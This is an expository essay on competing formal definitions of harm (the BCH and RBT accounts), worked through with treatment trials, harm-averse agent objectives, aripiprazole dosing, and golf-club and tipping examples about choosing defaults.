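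Richens and colleagues' own objection is that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients under the BCH definition, even though it leaves no type of patient worse off than no treatment would. Doctors would normally call Treatment 1 less effective for these patients rather than harmful. Drug trials usually measure harm against a placebo, not against the best option for each patient, which the doctor can't know. Richens and colleagues accept that comparing a treatment with the best option might suit a doctor who could observe the hidden factors. Their objection seems right for a warning on a drug's label, but less so for judging a doctor who had both drugs available.

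### Where the last four percentage points come from

The BCH figure of 0.20 for Treatment 2 depends on what the causal model contains. Beckers and colleagues don't give their model for this example, so the following equations are a reconstruction, and the figures derived from them are not in their paper.

The simplest model has only two variables, the treatment and the outcome. For the 4% of patients whom nothing could save, changing the treatment never changes the outcome, and the model has no other variable to hold fixed. Treatment 2 therefore doesn't cause their deaths, and its figure drops to 0.16, the same as Treatment 1's.

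This tie follows from how BCH harm works in a two-variable model where patients either live or die. The harm of an option is its death rate minus the share of patients whom no option would save. That share is the same for every option, so ranking options by harm is the same as ranking them by survival. The example was meant to show how harm can separate two treatments with equal survival rates, but BCH harm can't do so in this model.

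To get 0.20, the model has to record what killed the patient. One plausible set of equations is:

- K = 1 (the treatment kills the patient) if the patient takes Treatment 2 and is allergic. Otherwise K = 0.
- D = 1 (the disease kills the patient) if K = 0, the patient is not robust and the treatment has not cured the disease. Otherwise D = 0.
- The patient dies if K = 1 or D = 1.

Treatment 1 cures the disease in patients who are not resistant, and Treatment 2 cures it in patients who are not allergic.

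If a patient whom nothing could save gets Treatment 2, then K = 1 and D = 0. If we switch her to no treatment but hold D at its actual value of 0, she lives. Treatment 2 is therefore an actual cause of her death, and its harm figure rises to 0.20.

Suppose she gets Treatment 1 instead, so K = 0 and D = 1. If we switch her to Treatment 2 and hold K at 0, so that the allergic reaction doesn't kill her, the disease still does, because Treatment 2 doesn't cure allergic patients under these equations. No other contingency saves her either. The harm for Treatment 1 stays at 0.16, and both figures match the published ones.

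However, the story leaves open what Treatment 2 does to the disease in an allergic patient. Perhaps it clears the disease in everyone but kills some patients through an allergic side effect. Each type of patient still has the same outcome under each option as before. But if we switch our patient from Treatment 1 to Treatment 2 and hold K at 0, she now lives, because the drug clears the disease and the reaction doesn't kill her. Treatment 1 therefore becomes an actual cause of her death, and its figure also rises to 0.20.

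Another variation changes only the meaning of D, which is now 1 whenever the disease remains uncured and would be fatal, even if the treatment kills the patient first. When our patient takes Treatment 2, K and D are both 1. Switching her treatment no longer saves her, so Treatment 2's harm returns to 0.16.

| Causal model | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and outcome only | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
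| Cause of death recorded; Treatment 2 does not cure allergic patients | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Cause of death recorded; Treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Uncured disease recorded, whatever killed the patient | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

In all four models, the same patients live and die under each option, but only the second model makes Treatment 1 less harmful than Treatment 2. With no treatment as the default and no restriction on paths, the RBT figures are 0 and 0.10 in all four because they depend only on each patient's outcomes under the different options.

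### What a trial cannot show

Researchers could not check these labels by running a trial, because each patient gets only one option. If they tested each treatment against no treatment in its own very large randomised trial, 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients would survive in both trials.

In the trials, 20% of patients die after each treatment. The share who die but would have lived without the treatment can't exceed that 20%, and it could be as low as zero. A trial can't distinguish a patient whom the drug cured from one who would have recovered anyway, so the claim that Treatment 1 does nothing for 40% of patients is an assumption about individuals.

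The 10% figure for Treatment 2 also depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. The RBT harm would be 20% if every allergic patient were robust and zero if none were.

In statistical terms, trials identify the distribution of outcomes under each treatment but not their *joint distribution*, meaning how one person's outcomes under different treatments are related. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, show that with two options and two outcomes, a trial can identify the joint distribution only if one option always has the same outcome, which they call "a most unusual state of affairs".

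Labels for individual patients therefore have to come from an assumed causal model. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on harm. Both treatments would then have an upper limit of 0.20, and the preference for Treatment 1 would disappear.

### The dispute over personalised treatment

Precision medicine tries to fit treatments to individual patients, and researchers disagree about whether doctors should use such unobservable quantities at all. The statisticians Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of choosing the treatment that gives the better chance of recovery, given what is known about the patient. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern theory of causal models, want doctors also to consider the probability of benefit (that the patient would recover only if treated) and the probability of harm (that the patient would recover only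 if untreated).

The two rules can disagree sharply, as in an example from Mueller and Pearl that Dawid and Senn rework. In a trial, 49% of men recover with a drug and 21% without it. On this evidence alone, the drug might harm anywhere from none of the men to 21% of them. Mueller and Pearl add data on men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of these men, 49% took it and recovered, 21% took it and did not recover, 21% declined it and recovered, and 9% declined it and did not recover.

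If every man took the drug, 49% would recover, and the men who chose it and recovered already make up that whole 49%. So none of the men who declined it would have recovered with it. But 21% of all men declined it and recovered, so the drug would have harmed them. By the same reasoning, the drug benefits 49% of men. Women had the same trial results but made different choices, and the share of women harmed is zero.

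Suppose a doctor takes "first, do no harm" to mean that the probability of benefit must be more than three times the probability of harm. Since 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21, the doctor doesn't give men the drug, and 21% of them recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical, and they call the whole approach "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) similarly argue in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that when the outcome is death, policies that give extra weight to this kind of harm will generally lead to more deaths. They add that patients will almost never find out whether a treatment harmed them in this sense, so nobody can evaluate such a policy by direct observation.

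In the example, 70% of men recover if doctors let them choose whether to take the drug, which is better than treating every man or treating none. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, use this to argue that doctors don't need counterfactuals to detect the harm. Doctors can ask patients which treatment they would choose and compare average outcomes with and without the drug within each group. Among men who would decline the drug, it lowers the recovery rate by 70 percentage points. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, with both kinds of data, Mueller and Pearl's method detects some harm exactly when the treatment is worse on average for one of these two groups.

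This result concerns whether harm occurs somewhere in a population, not which individuals the treatment harms, except in extreme cases like this one. It also requires the men in the trial to resemble the men who chose for themselves, which Dawid and Senn consider implausible. They point to an arthritis study whose two parts had nearly identical designs but enrolled noticeably different patients.

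Critics have also argued that preferences about harm are incoherent. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagine a choice between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1 in 6 chance of death and the other with a 1 in 7 chance. Their decision rule gives credit only when the chosen game spares someone whom the other would have killed, and it halves the credit if the chosen game is the safer one. If the two outcomes are independent, the riskier game scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The safer game scores half of 6/7 × 1/6, or 3/42, so the rule selects the riskier game.

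Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that giving extra weight to harm can be reasonable with the same numbers in a different setting. A judge can release a defendant or impose bail, and the chance of rearrest is 1 in 6 after release and 1 in 7 with bail. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants but causes one for about 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm bail causes. The paper also proves that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided they are defined over everything that could have happened and not only what did.

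These preferences are provably coherent, but Koch and colleagues note that trials identify the expected value only for a limited, *additive* class of these utilities. A rule that gives harm extra weight falls outside this class because it requires the probability of harm, not just the difference between benefit and harm.

Another argument concerns choices among three or more treatments. Sawant and Stensrud, in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, use a made-up tuberculosis example with six outcomes, scored from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

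| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

All three options have an average outcome of 3.5. No matter how each patient's outcomes under the three options are related, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever the new option benefits at least as many patients as it harms could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment.

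The circle depends on changing the baseline at each step. If every comparison uses the same default action, each treatment has a single RBT harm figure, so the ranking can't be circular. Koch and colleagues similarly find that rankings can be circular when they depend on the menu of options, but not when they come from a "context-dependent" comparison.

Beckers and colleagues read the dispute as a simpler version of their disagreement with Richens and colleagues. In their formulation, Mueller and Pearl's rule is to treat if the probability of benefit is greater than (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. Setting λ to 0 gives Dawid and Senn's rule, because the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm equals the average effect. Mueller and Pearl also use "no treatment" as the default, as Richens and colleagues do in this case. Beckers and colleagues conclude that their objections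 to the RBT definition also apply to Mueller and Pearl.

The algebra is right, and it applies to the two treatments: Dawid and Senn's rule ranks them equally, while any λ above 0 ranks Treatment 1 higher. But this reading leaves out the objection that nobody can observe the probability of harm. That objection also applies to the BCH figures, since nobody can observe whether a patient who died on Treatment 1 would have lived on Treatment 2. It doesn't apply only when the BCH figures add nothing to survival rates. This happens in the two-variable model, where choosing the least harmful option is the same as following Dawid and Senn's rule, and a trial provides enough information to do that.

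### Different labels for the same patient

A researcher could build one high-level model from each definition and test a network against both. Suppose the network takes a patient's three factors, along with the treatment and outcome, as input and outputs whether the treatment harmed the patient. With the published figures, the two models give different answers for 16% of patients on Treatment 1 and 10% of patients on Treatment 2. The table of eight types shows which patients these are.

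The models also make different predictions for interchange interventions. Suppose the base is an allergic patient who is neither robust nor resistant and who dies on Treatment 2, and the source is a robust patient. The researcher copies from source to base only the part of the network's state that is supposed to store whether the patient would survive untreated. The RBT model predicts that the answer changes from "not harmed" to "harmed". The BCH model predicts "harmed" both before and after the swap, because Treatment 1 would have saved the patient in either case. For a patient whom nothing could save, the BCH model makes no prediction until someone decides which variables record the cause of death and what Treatment 2 does to the disease in allergic patients.

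## Choosing a drug dose: harm as part of an agent's objective

Doctors and automated systems that recommend treatments have to choose one before anyone knows how it will turn out. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson therefore include RBT harm in the objective that an agent maximises. A network trained to choose actions might then compute harm as an intermediate step without labelling anything as harmful.

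### A penalty for harm

The earlier result about expected benefit and harm is their Theorem 1. It splits the expected utility of any action into three parts:

expected utility = expected utility of the default + expected benefit − expected harm.

Benefit and harm have equal weight here. To give harm more weight, Richens and colleagues replace the utility U with the *harm-penalised utility*

V = U − λh,

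where h is the RBT harm and λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. Harm then has a weight of 1 + λ in the sum above. An agent with λ = 1 requires two units of benefit for each unit of harm, and one with λ = 0 is an ordinary utility maximiser.

Expected utility is a *factual* objective, meaning it depends only on the action, the background and the outcome, so an agent can estimate it from data. The harm term in the new objective also depends on what would have happened under the default action, and estimating that requires a causal model.

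### Three agents and one investment

Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with mean $100 and standard deviation $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds a fixed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default action is to leave the investment unchanged (K = 1).

| Action | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
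|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $158 |
| Clever trade | $110 | $100 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $51 |

(The paper's appendix has a sign error in the harm of cancelling, which doesn't affect the result.)

The first agent maximises the expected return, so it multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

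The second agent is averse to risk and subtracts λ times the variance from the expected return. For this agent:

1. Multiplying by K scores 100K − 10,000K²λ. Unless λ is tiny, the best K is 1/(200λ), which scores 1/(4λ).
2. The clever trade scores 110 − 10,000λ.
3. Cancelling scores 80, because $80 for certain has no variance.

Cancelling scores higher than multiplying once 1/(4λ) falls below 80, which happens when λ exceeds 0.003125 (the paper's main text gives 0.0032). The clever trade scores only 78.75 at that threshold, and it doesn't score highest at any value of λ. As λ rises, the agent therefore reduces K from 20 to 1.6 and then cancels the investment, although the clever trade would always have left Alice $10 better off than doing nothing. All of the trade's variance comes from the market and would have been there anyway, but the agent's objective penalizes it just as much as variance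 that the agent adds.

The third agent subtracts λ times the expected harm. Raising K by one adds $100 to the expected return and $8.33 to the expected harm, so this agent multiplies by 20 when λ is below about 11.9, chooses the clever trade when λ is higher, and never cancels.

A harm-averse agent can still take large risks, though. With λ = 10, an agent that seems very averse to harm still multiplies the investment by 20. This gives Alice a 16% chance of losing money, with an average loss of about $1,050 when she does.

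### The dose of aripiprazole

The paper's more realistic example concerns aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose-response model comes from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which pooled five randomised trials in schizoaffective patients. Utility is the improvement in a patient's symptoms, in points on a standard scale, and the default action is a dose of zero. The average improvement rises with the dose up to 19.3 mg a day and then declines. Improvement also varies more between patients as the dose increases, so a higher dose leaves more room for a patient to do worse than without the drug.

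The best dose falls from 19.3 mg for an agent with λ = 0 to 17.3 mg for one with λ = 100. Richens and colleagues also report that a dose below the peak can reduce harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%. Under the published parameters, that dose is about 16.3 mg, lower than an agent with λ = 100 would choose. At 17.3 mg, harm is about 78% lower and the effect 0.9% smaller.

These percentages describe a very small quantity. At the peak dose, the same parameters give an average improvement of 10.4 points and an expected harm of about 0.005 points, so λ has to be this large to make a difference. Harm here means only that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. The utility function excludes side effects, which are probably what most people would think of first.

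The harm figures also assume that each patient's noise term is the same at every dose, so it cancels in the comparison between the actual outcome and the outcome at a dose of zero. If the noise at the two doses were unrelated, many more patients would do worse on the drug than off it. As with the two treatments, trials can't show whether this assumption holds.

### What the theorems prove

The remaining theorems concern agents in general. In them, an action is *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent could maximise it by taking a strictly harmful action. Treatment 2 in the earlier example is strictly harmful when the default is no treatment, because Treatment 1 has the same survival rate and causes no RBT harm.

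Theorems 3 and 4 also require *outcome dependence*. For any two relevant actions, the best outcome under one must be better for the person than the worst outcome under the other. Otherwise one action would be at least as good as the other whatever the outcomes, and the agent could choose between them without learning about outcomes. A *distributional shift* here is a change in how outcomes depend on actions and hidden factors. The agent may retrain after the shift, but its objective stays the same.

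- **Theorem 2.** For any λ above 0, harm-penalised utility is not strictly harmful in any environment. If another action had at least as much utility and less harm, it would have a higher score.
- **Theorem 3.** If the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, there is a shift after which maximising expected utility is strictly harmful.
- **Theorem 4.** If it is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions, then for every factual objective there is a shift after which that objective is strictly harmful.

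Theorem 4 is the most ambitious because it covers rewards learned from human feedback as well as utility. Suppose the people who train a medical system penalise deaths after Treatment 2 more than deaths after Treatment 1. The system then prefers Treatment 1, as they intended. Now suppose the hidden factors change so that Treatment 2 kills only patients who would have died anyway, while Treatment 1 kills some who would have lived, and both survival rates remain at 80%. The system's data look the same as before, so after retraining it still prefers Treatment 1, which is now the more harmful choice. The proof uses pairs of environments like these, with identical outcome statistics but different harms.

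However, the same construction causes trouble for the harm-averse agent, because if the data are identical before and after the shift, the agent can't learn from them that the harms have changed. Theorem 2 protects the agent only by assuming that it has the correct causal model of the new environment. The theorems therefore compare an agent that has been given the truth about counterfactuals with agents that have only data. When the model is unknown, the paper falls back on an upper limit on harm, but this limit depends only on outcome statistics, so it would also be the same in both environments.

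The results are narrower than they look in two other ways. First, an agent that maximises expected utility can be strictly harmful only when two actions tie exactly, since otherwise no alternative has at least as much utility. The proof of Theorem 3 constructs such a tie between the default action and one other, but an agent that chose the default in a tie would not be strictly harmful there. Second, Theorem 4 fails as stated for an objective that rewards only the default action. The default has zero harm by definition, so an agent that always takes it is never strictly harmful, even if it leaves half its patients to die. The proof avoids this case by limiting which actions the agent can choose.

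The theorems prove that no score based only on actions, backgrounds and outcomes can track RBT harm in every environment. They don't show that the troublesome shifts are likely or that the resulting harm is large. They also don't rule out a network trained on outcomes learning to represent counterfactuals, because they concern objectives, not what a network computes internally.

### If the default is in dispute

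The theorems hold for any default action, so they can't be used to choose one. Suppose Treatment 2 is the default because it is the standard of care. Its harm is then zero, while the harm of Treatment 1 is 0.16, the share of patients who die on it but would have lived on Treatment 2. Treatment 1 is now the strictly harmful action, and an agent with any λ above 0 chooses Treatment 2.

The investment example changes just as much if the default is to keep Alice's money out of the market, as it might be for an adviser who needs permission to invest. Ordinary market losses then count as harm, including those that remain after the clever trade, so the trade's expected harm rises from zero to about $27. The harm-averse agent multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is below about 10.7 and cancels it if λ is higher. It never makes the clever trade, the same behaviour the paper criticises in the risk-averse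 agent.

The general conclusion still holds because, with either default, an agent needs counterfactual information to avoid strictly harmful actions. But we can't claim that a particular agent is harmful without agreeing on the default.

### Different agents, same choices

A high-level model of a harm-averse agent needs at least the following, for each available action:

- the utility of the outcome in each possible state of the hidden factors, with the probability of each state;
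- the utility that the default action would have brought in the same state;
- the harm, which is the shortfall between the two, or zero;
- the score, which is the expected utility minus λ times the expected harm.

The output is the action with the highest score. The modeller has to supply λ and the default action, and the default may be a rule and not a single action, since standard care differs from patient to patient. (The BCH definition has the same complication. Beckers and colleagues write that the default utility should really be a function of the context, although a single value is enough for their examples.)

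A researcher can't work out λ or the default from an agent's choices if the agent knows the outcome of every action. Higher utility never means more harm, so the action with the highest utility also has the highest score, whatever the default and however large λ is. Choices under uncertainty can help, but they may not be enough to determine λ and the default.

Suppose an untreated patient has a utility of 4 and a patient on the standard drug has a utility of 6. A new drug gives three quarters of patients a utility of 10 and the rest 0, so its expected utility is 7.5. Agent A's default is no treatment, and its λ is 3. Agent B's default is the standard drug, and its λ is 2.

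| | Expected utility | Harm for A | Score for A | Harm for B | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Standard drug | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| New drug | 7.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Both agents choose the standard drug, whereas an agent with λ = 0 would choose the new one. We can therefore tell from their choices that both are averse to harm, but not how averse they are or which baseline they measure harm against.

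More cases of the same kind would not help distinguish the agents. If the new drug fails with probability p, A subtracts 3 × 4p and B subtracts 2 × 6p, and both equal 12p. The agents therefore agree for every failure rate, and for every benefit above 6 when the drug works. They also agree when the other two utilities vary, provided that giving no treatment is always worth two thirds as much as giving the standard drug.

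A researcher who could present different cases could tell A and B apart. For example, if the new drug gives half of patients an outcome of 8 and the other half 5, A chooses it because 5 is still better than no treatment, while B stays with the standard drug. But a data set might contain no such cases, for instance because the outcomes with and without standard treatment always rise and fall together.

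An interchange intervention can distinguish the agents without any new kinds of input. The base is the case in the table, and the source is a case in which no treatment is worth 1 and the standard drug is worth 1.5, which keeps the same proportion. The researcher copies from the source into the base only the part of the network's state that is supposed to store the value of no treatment. In the model of A, the expected harm of the new drug falls to 0.25 and its score rises to 6.75, so the predicted choice switches to the new drug. In the model of B, neither the new drug's score of 4.5 nor the predicted choice changes. The intervention combines a value of 1 for no treatment with a value of 6 for the standard drug, which no input in the data set does.

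### How much behaviour reveals about perceived harm

So far, the observer has known what each agent believes about its patients. In practice, an observer would have to infer these beliefs too, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how far that is possible. Bellot, Richens and Everitt assume that an AI acts as if it had an internal causal model, and that this model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. They then ask how much harm the AI believes a decision causes, compared with a known baseline decision. Utility is either 0 or 1, so the perceived harm is the probability, in the AI's model, that the decision fails and the baseline would have succeeded.

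Their Theorem 6 gives upper and lower limits on this probability, but the printed formulas are wrong. For Treatment 2, with a survival rate of 80% against 50% for no treatment, they put the harm between 0.3 and 0.5, although its death rate is only 0.2. The printed limits belong to a different quantity, the share of patients who would survive either way. Writing s for the survival rate under the decision and s₀ for the rate under the baseline, the correct limits are

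max(0, s₀ − s) ≤ perceived harm ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s).

For Treatment 2 this gives the range found earlier from trial data, 0 to 0.2. An AI that predicts survival perfectly would make the same predictions whether it believed that Treatment 2 harms nobody or that it harms every patient who dies after taking it. The paper's broader point, that behaviour narrows down an AI's beliefs about harm without fully determining them, still holds. If each of the AI's survival rates might be off by up to 0.1, the range widens to between 0 and 0.3. An observer who doesn't know the AI's baseline is more uncertain still.

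Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to generalise to goal-directed tasks with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. But being grounded already means being able to predict the results of each action, and a grounded AI can still hold any belief about harm within these limits. Bellot and colleagues also use the causal model in their 2025 bounds only to describe behaviour. They make no claim about how the AI arrives at its decisions, which is what an interchange intervention would test.

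### Doses, tolerances and finite ranges

In the drug example, the network outputs a treatment from a short list, so it's easy to tell whether the output matches a prediction. But a dose can take any value in a range. If the high-level model predicts 17.3 mg after a swap and the network outputs 17.4 mg, the researcher needs a *tolerance* to decide whether they match.

The tolerance affects which models a test can distinguish. With the aripiprazole parameters, an agent with λ = 10 chooses about 18.7 mg, 0.6 mg less than an agent with no harm aversion. With a tolerance of 1 mg, the test would treat these two doses as matching but would still distinguish both from the 17.3 mg chosen by an agent with λ = 100. The tolerance is therefore another free parameter, and a researcher should choose it before running the test, considering the rival models.

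Continuous variables are a bigger obstacle for the BCH definition. Applying it requires checking every alternative action and contingency, which is possible only if the variables have finite ranges. Richens and colleagues conclude that it can't be used for the dose-response model. A modeller could get around this by rounding doses to whole milligrams and improvements to whole points, but rounding also discards information. For example, the doses chosen by agents with λ = 0 and λ = 10 both round to 19 mg.

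## Golf clubs and restaurant tips: who sets the default

Drug trials usually supply a default, since they compare a treatment with a placebo or standard care. Everyday actions seldom come with a comparison, so the modeller has to find one in the background of the story. Both groups argue over how to choose the default, using small examples about golf clubs, tips and a robbery.

### One equation, two verdicts

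Beckers, Chockler and Halpern take a case from *Causal Accounts of Harming* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2022) in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs. The causal model needs only two variables. G is 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs and 0 if not, and O is 1 if Robin has clubs and 0 if not. The equation is O = G, and Robin's utility equals O.

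Giving Robin the clubs would have led to a better outcome, so the BCH verdict depends entirely on H1, the condition that the outcome is worse than the default. Beckers and colleagues see nothing in the story that entitles Robin to expect clubs, so they set the default utility d to 0, and Batman does no harm. They then add that Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy of many years, at the start of every past season. With this background, d is 1, and Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs.

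Tipping works the same way. A waiter in the United States depends on tips and almost always gets them, so a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is to receive none, so leaving nothing does no harm.

The default also affects the amount of harm. Beckers and colleagues suppose that Alice's bill is $100, that the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and that the customary tip is 20%, so d = 0.2. If Alice has $30 in cash and leaves $1, the harm is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. If she has only $5 and no other way to pay, leaving $1 causes a harm of 0.04, because $5 was the most she could have left. Leaving all $5 causes no harm, although the waiter still ends up below the default. With a default of 0, the harm is zero in all these cases.

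In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson reach the same verdicts on the golf clubs by using a default action. Batman has no duty to give Robin clubs, so the default is to keep them. Keeping them is then compared with itself, which gives zero harm whatever Robin's utility function. But if a clerk in a golf shop withholds clubs that a customer has already paid for, the obvious default is to hand them over, and the harm is 1. A fixed default action works less well for Alice's tip. If the default is to leave $20 and she has only $5, leaving the $5 causes a harm of 0.15, even though she could not have left $20. The modeller would need a default policy instead, such as leaving 20% or as much of it as she can.

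In *Well-Being Counterfactualist Accounts of Harm and Benefit*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2021) ask whether we can always tell if an event harms someone by comparing how well off they would be with and without it. If Beckers and colleagues are right about tips, we can't, because neither level of well-being differs between the two countries.

Other philosophers have tried to handle the golf clubs case without a default. Justin Klocksiem proposed a solution within the comparative account, and *Doing Harm* raises three sets of problems for it. Neil Feit, whose exchange with Carlson and colleagues includes *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits*, has defended the idea that failing to benefit people can harm them. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* analyses harm as a negative influence on well-being. This seems to suit the golf clubs case, since Batman's decision leaves Robin's life as it was.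 But we would still have to decide whether an unpaid tip is a negative influence on an American waiter's well-being or just the absence of a positive one.

### A doctor who follows the guidelines

The definitions can also give different results when each has a sensible default. In the example of the doctor whose patient has a rare allergic reaction to a standard drug, suppose the patient's utility is 0.6 if she stays ill, 1 if the drug cures her and 0.1 if she has the reaction.

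Under the BCH definition, with a cure as the default, the doctor causes a harm of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Under the RBT definition, the harm is also 0.5 if the default is no treatment, but zero if the default is to follow the guidelines.

The guideline default fails here because the RBT calculation applies the default action to this patient, including her allergy, and so gets 0.1 on both sides of the comparison. A default utility doesn't have to result from any action in her case. The modeller can set it to what the drug usually achieves, and H2 then checks whether anything better was possible for her.

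Beckers and colleagues consider this zero a flaw in the RBT definition. Richens and colleagues reply that it follows from arithmetic, because the action is being compared with itself. They argue that the BCH definition instead relies on an assumption that can be false, namely that nobody at or above the default utility suffers harm.

They avoid the zero by asking about the drug instead of the doctor, but this works only if the question is worded carefully. A label of "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't show whether the annotator was thinking of the drug or the doctor.

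### Golf clubs that would have stopped a robbery

Richens and colleagues designed their own counterexample to the BCH definition. Batman again has no obligation to give away his golf clubs, and keeps them. He doesn't know that Eve is planning to rob Robin. She wouldn't dare if Robin were holding a golf club, but he isn't, so she robs him.

Suppose Robin's utility is 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if he has no clubs but nobody robs him, and 1 if he has clubs and nobody robs him. Richens and colleagues point out that the default utility d must be above 0 for Eve to harm Robin. But then Batman harms Robin too, since Robin is below the default and would have been better off with the clubs. They think Batman merely failed to benefit Robin, as he did in the original story.

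Beckers and colleagues accept the verdict and deny that it is a problem. The natural default in both stories is having no clubs and not being robbed. Robin is at that default in the first story and below it in the second, and they regard being without clubs as very different from being robbed.

The two definitions give different results because the BCH definition uses a default utility for the person who may be harmed, while the RBT definition uses a default action for the person who acts. Under the BCH definition with d = 0.5, Batman and Eve each cause a harm of 0.5. Under the RBT definition, Batman's default is to keep the clubs and Eve's is not to rob anyone, so he causes no harm and she causes a harm of 0.5. The BCH definition could match these figures only with a different d for each of them, even though they affect the same man in the same context.

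This difference can also make the RBT definition the stricter one. In the version of the golf-clubs story that *Doing Harm* discusses, the Joker persuades Batman to keep the clubs. There is no robbery, so Robin stays at his default of 0.5 and nobody harms him under the BCH definition. But if the Joker's default is to say nothing, Robin would have received the clubs had the Joker followed it, so the Joker causes an RBT harm of 0.5.

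| Action | Default utility | BCH harm | Default action | RBT harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribes the standard drug | 1 | 0.5 | Follow the guidelines | 0 |
| Batman keeps the clubs, and Eve robs Robin | 0.5 | 0.5 | Keep the clubs | 0 |
| Eve robs Robin | 0.5 | 0.5 | Don't rob him | 0.5 |
| Joker persuades Batman to keep the clubs | 0.5 | 0 | Say nothing | 0.5 |

The BCH verdict on Batman also applies to other people. If any of ten friends could have given Robin a golf club, each harmed him by not doing so, provided the model contains a variable for each friend. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) discusses the same problem for causation. If one neighbour's failure to water some flowers caused them to die, it seems that every other neighbour's failure did too, even if nobody had asked that neighbour to water them.

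Their solution is to rank possible worlds by how normal they are. A change counts in the test for causation only if it leads to a world at least as normal as the actual one. If a neighbour promised to water the flowers, the world in which she waters them is at least as normal as the actual world, so her failure to water them is a cause. If she made no promise, her failure is not a cause.

We can apply this test to the robbery, although neither side does so. The actual world contains the robbery and the alternative contains the gift of the golf clubs, and both acts are unusual. By Halpern and Hitchcock's rough guideline, neither world is more normal than the other, nor are they equally normal, so the change doesn't count and Batman doesn't cause the robbery. Eve still does, because a world in which she leaves Robin alone is more normal. Both verdicts match those of RBT.

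However, the doctor's case then gets the same wrong result as it did under the RBT definition. Withholding a standard drug is unusual, so by the same guideline the drug doesn't cause the allergic reaction. The modeller could avoid this by ranking a rare reaction as less normal than an unusual prescription, but would then have to choose that ranking too. Beckers and colleagues mention that other researchers add norms to the definition of causation, but they set the matter aside.

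### The dispute over moral neutrality

Beckers and colleagues believe the robbery case shows a deeper disagreement. They take judgments about harm to be morally neutral. A forest fire can harm people without any wrongdoing, and Batman can harm Robin without deserving blame. They think Richens and colleagues confuse harm with blame. Batman's obligations are the same whether or not Eve is waiting, so a definition that takes its default from his obligations must treat both stories the same way.

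Richens and colleagues deny that their default action is a moral standard. They point out that if a doctor can offer only Treatment 2 or nothing, Treatment 2 may be the morally better choice even though its RBT harm is positive.

Neither formula contains a term for duty or blame, but both sides make a moral judgment when they choose the default. Richens and colleagues choose "keep the clubs" because Batman has no ethical obligation to give them away. Beckers and colleagues choose "no clubs" because Robin isn't entitled to expect any, and entitlement is also a moral notion. In their later paper, they make the weaker claim that harm, unlike blame, "does not always contain a moral dimension", and they hope for a theory that covers both.

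The dispute affects how we interpret a network's outputs. Suppose a network trained on human labels outputs "no" when asked whether Batman harmed Robin in the robbery story. It might be comparing Batman's action with a default action, or it might have learned from annotators who answered "no" because they didn't blame Batman.

### Where a default could come from

The examples so far have drawn their defaults from custom, entitlement, duty and what usually happens. These sources often agree, so their differences are easy to overlook. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish a descriptive sense of "normal", meaning statistically common, from a prescriptive sense, meaning in line with a norm. The norm may be a moral rule, a law, an institution's policy or a standard of proper functioning, such as how a heart is supposed to work. They think people often use one sense as a shortcut for the other, sometimes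 with bad results, as when schools forced left-handed children to write with their right hands.

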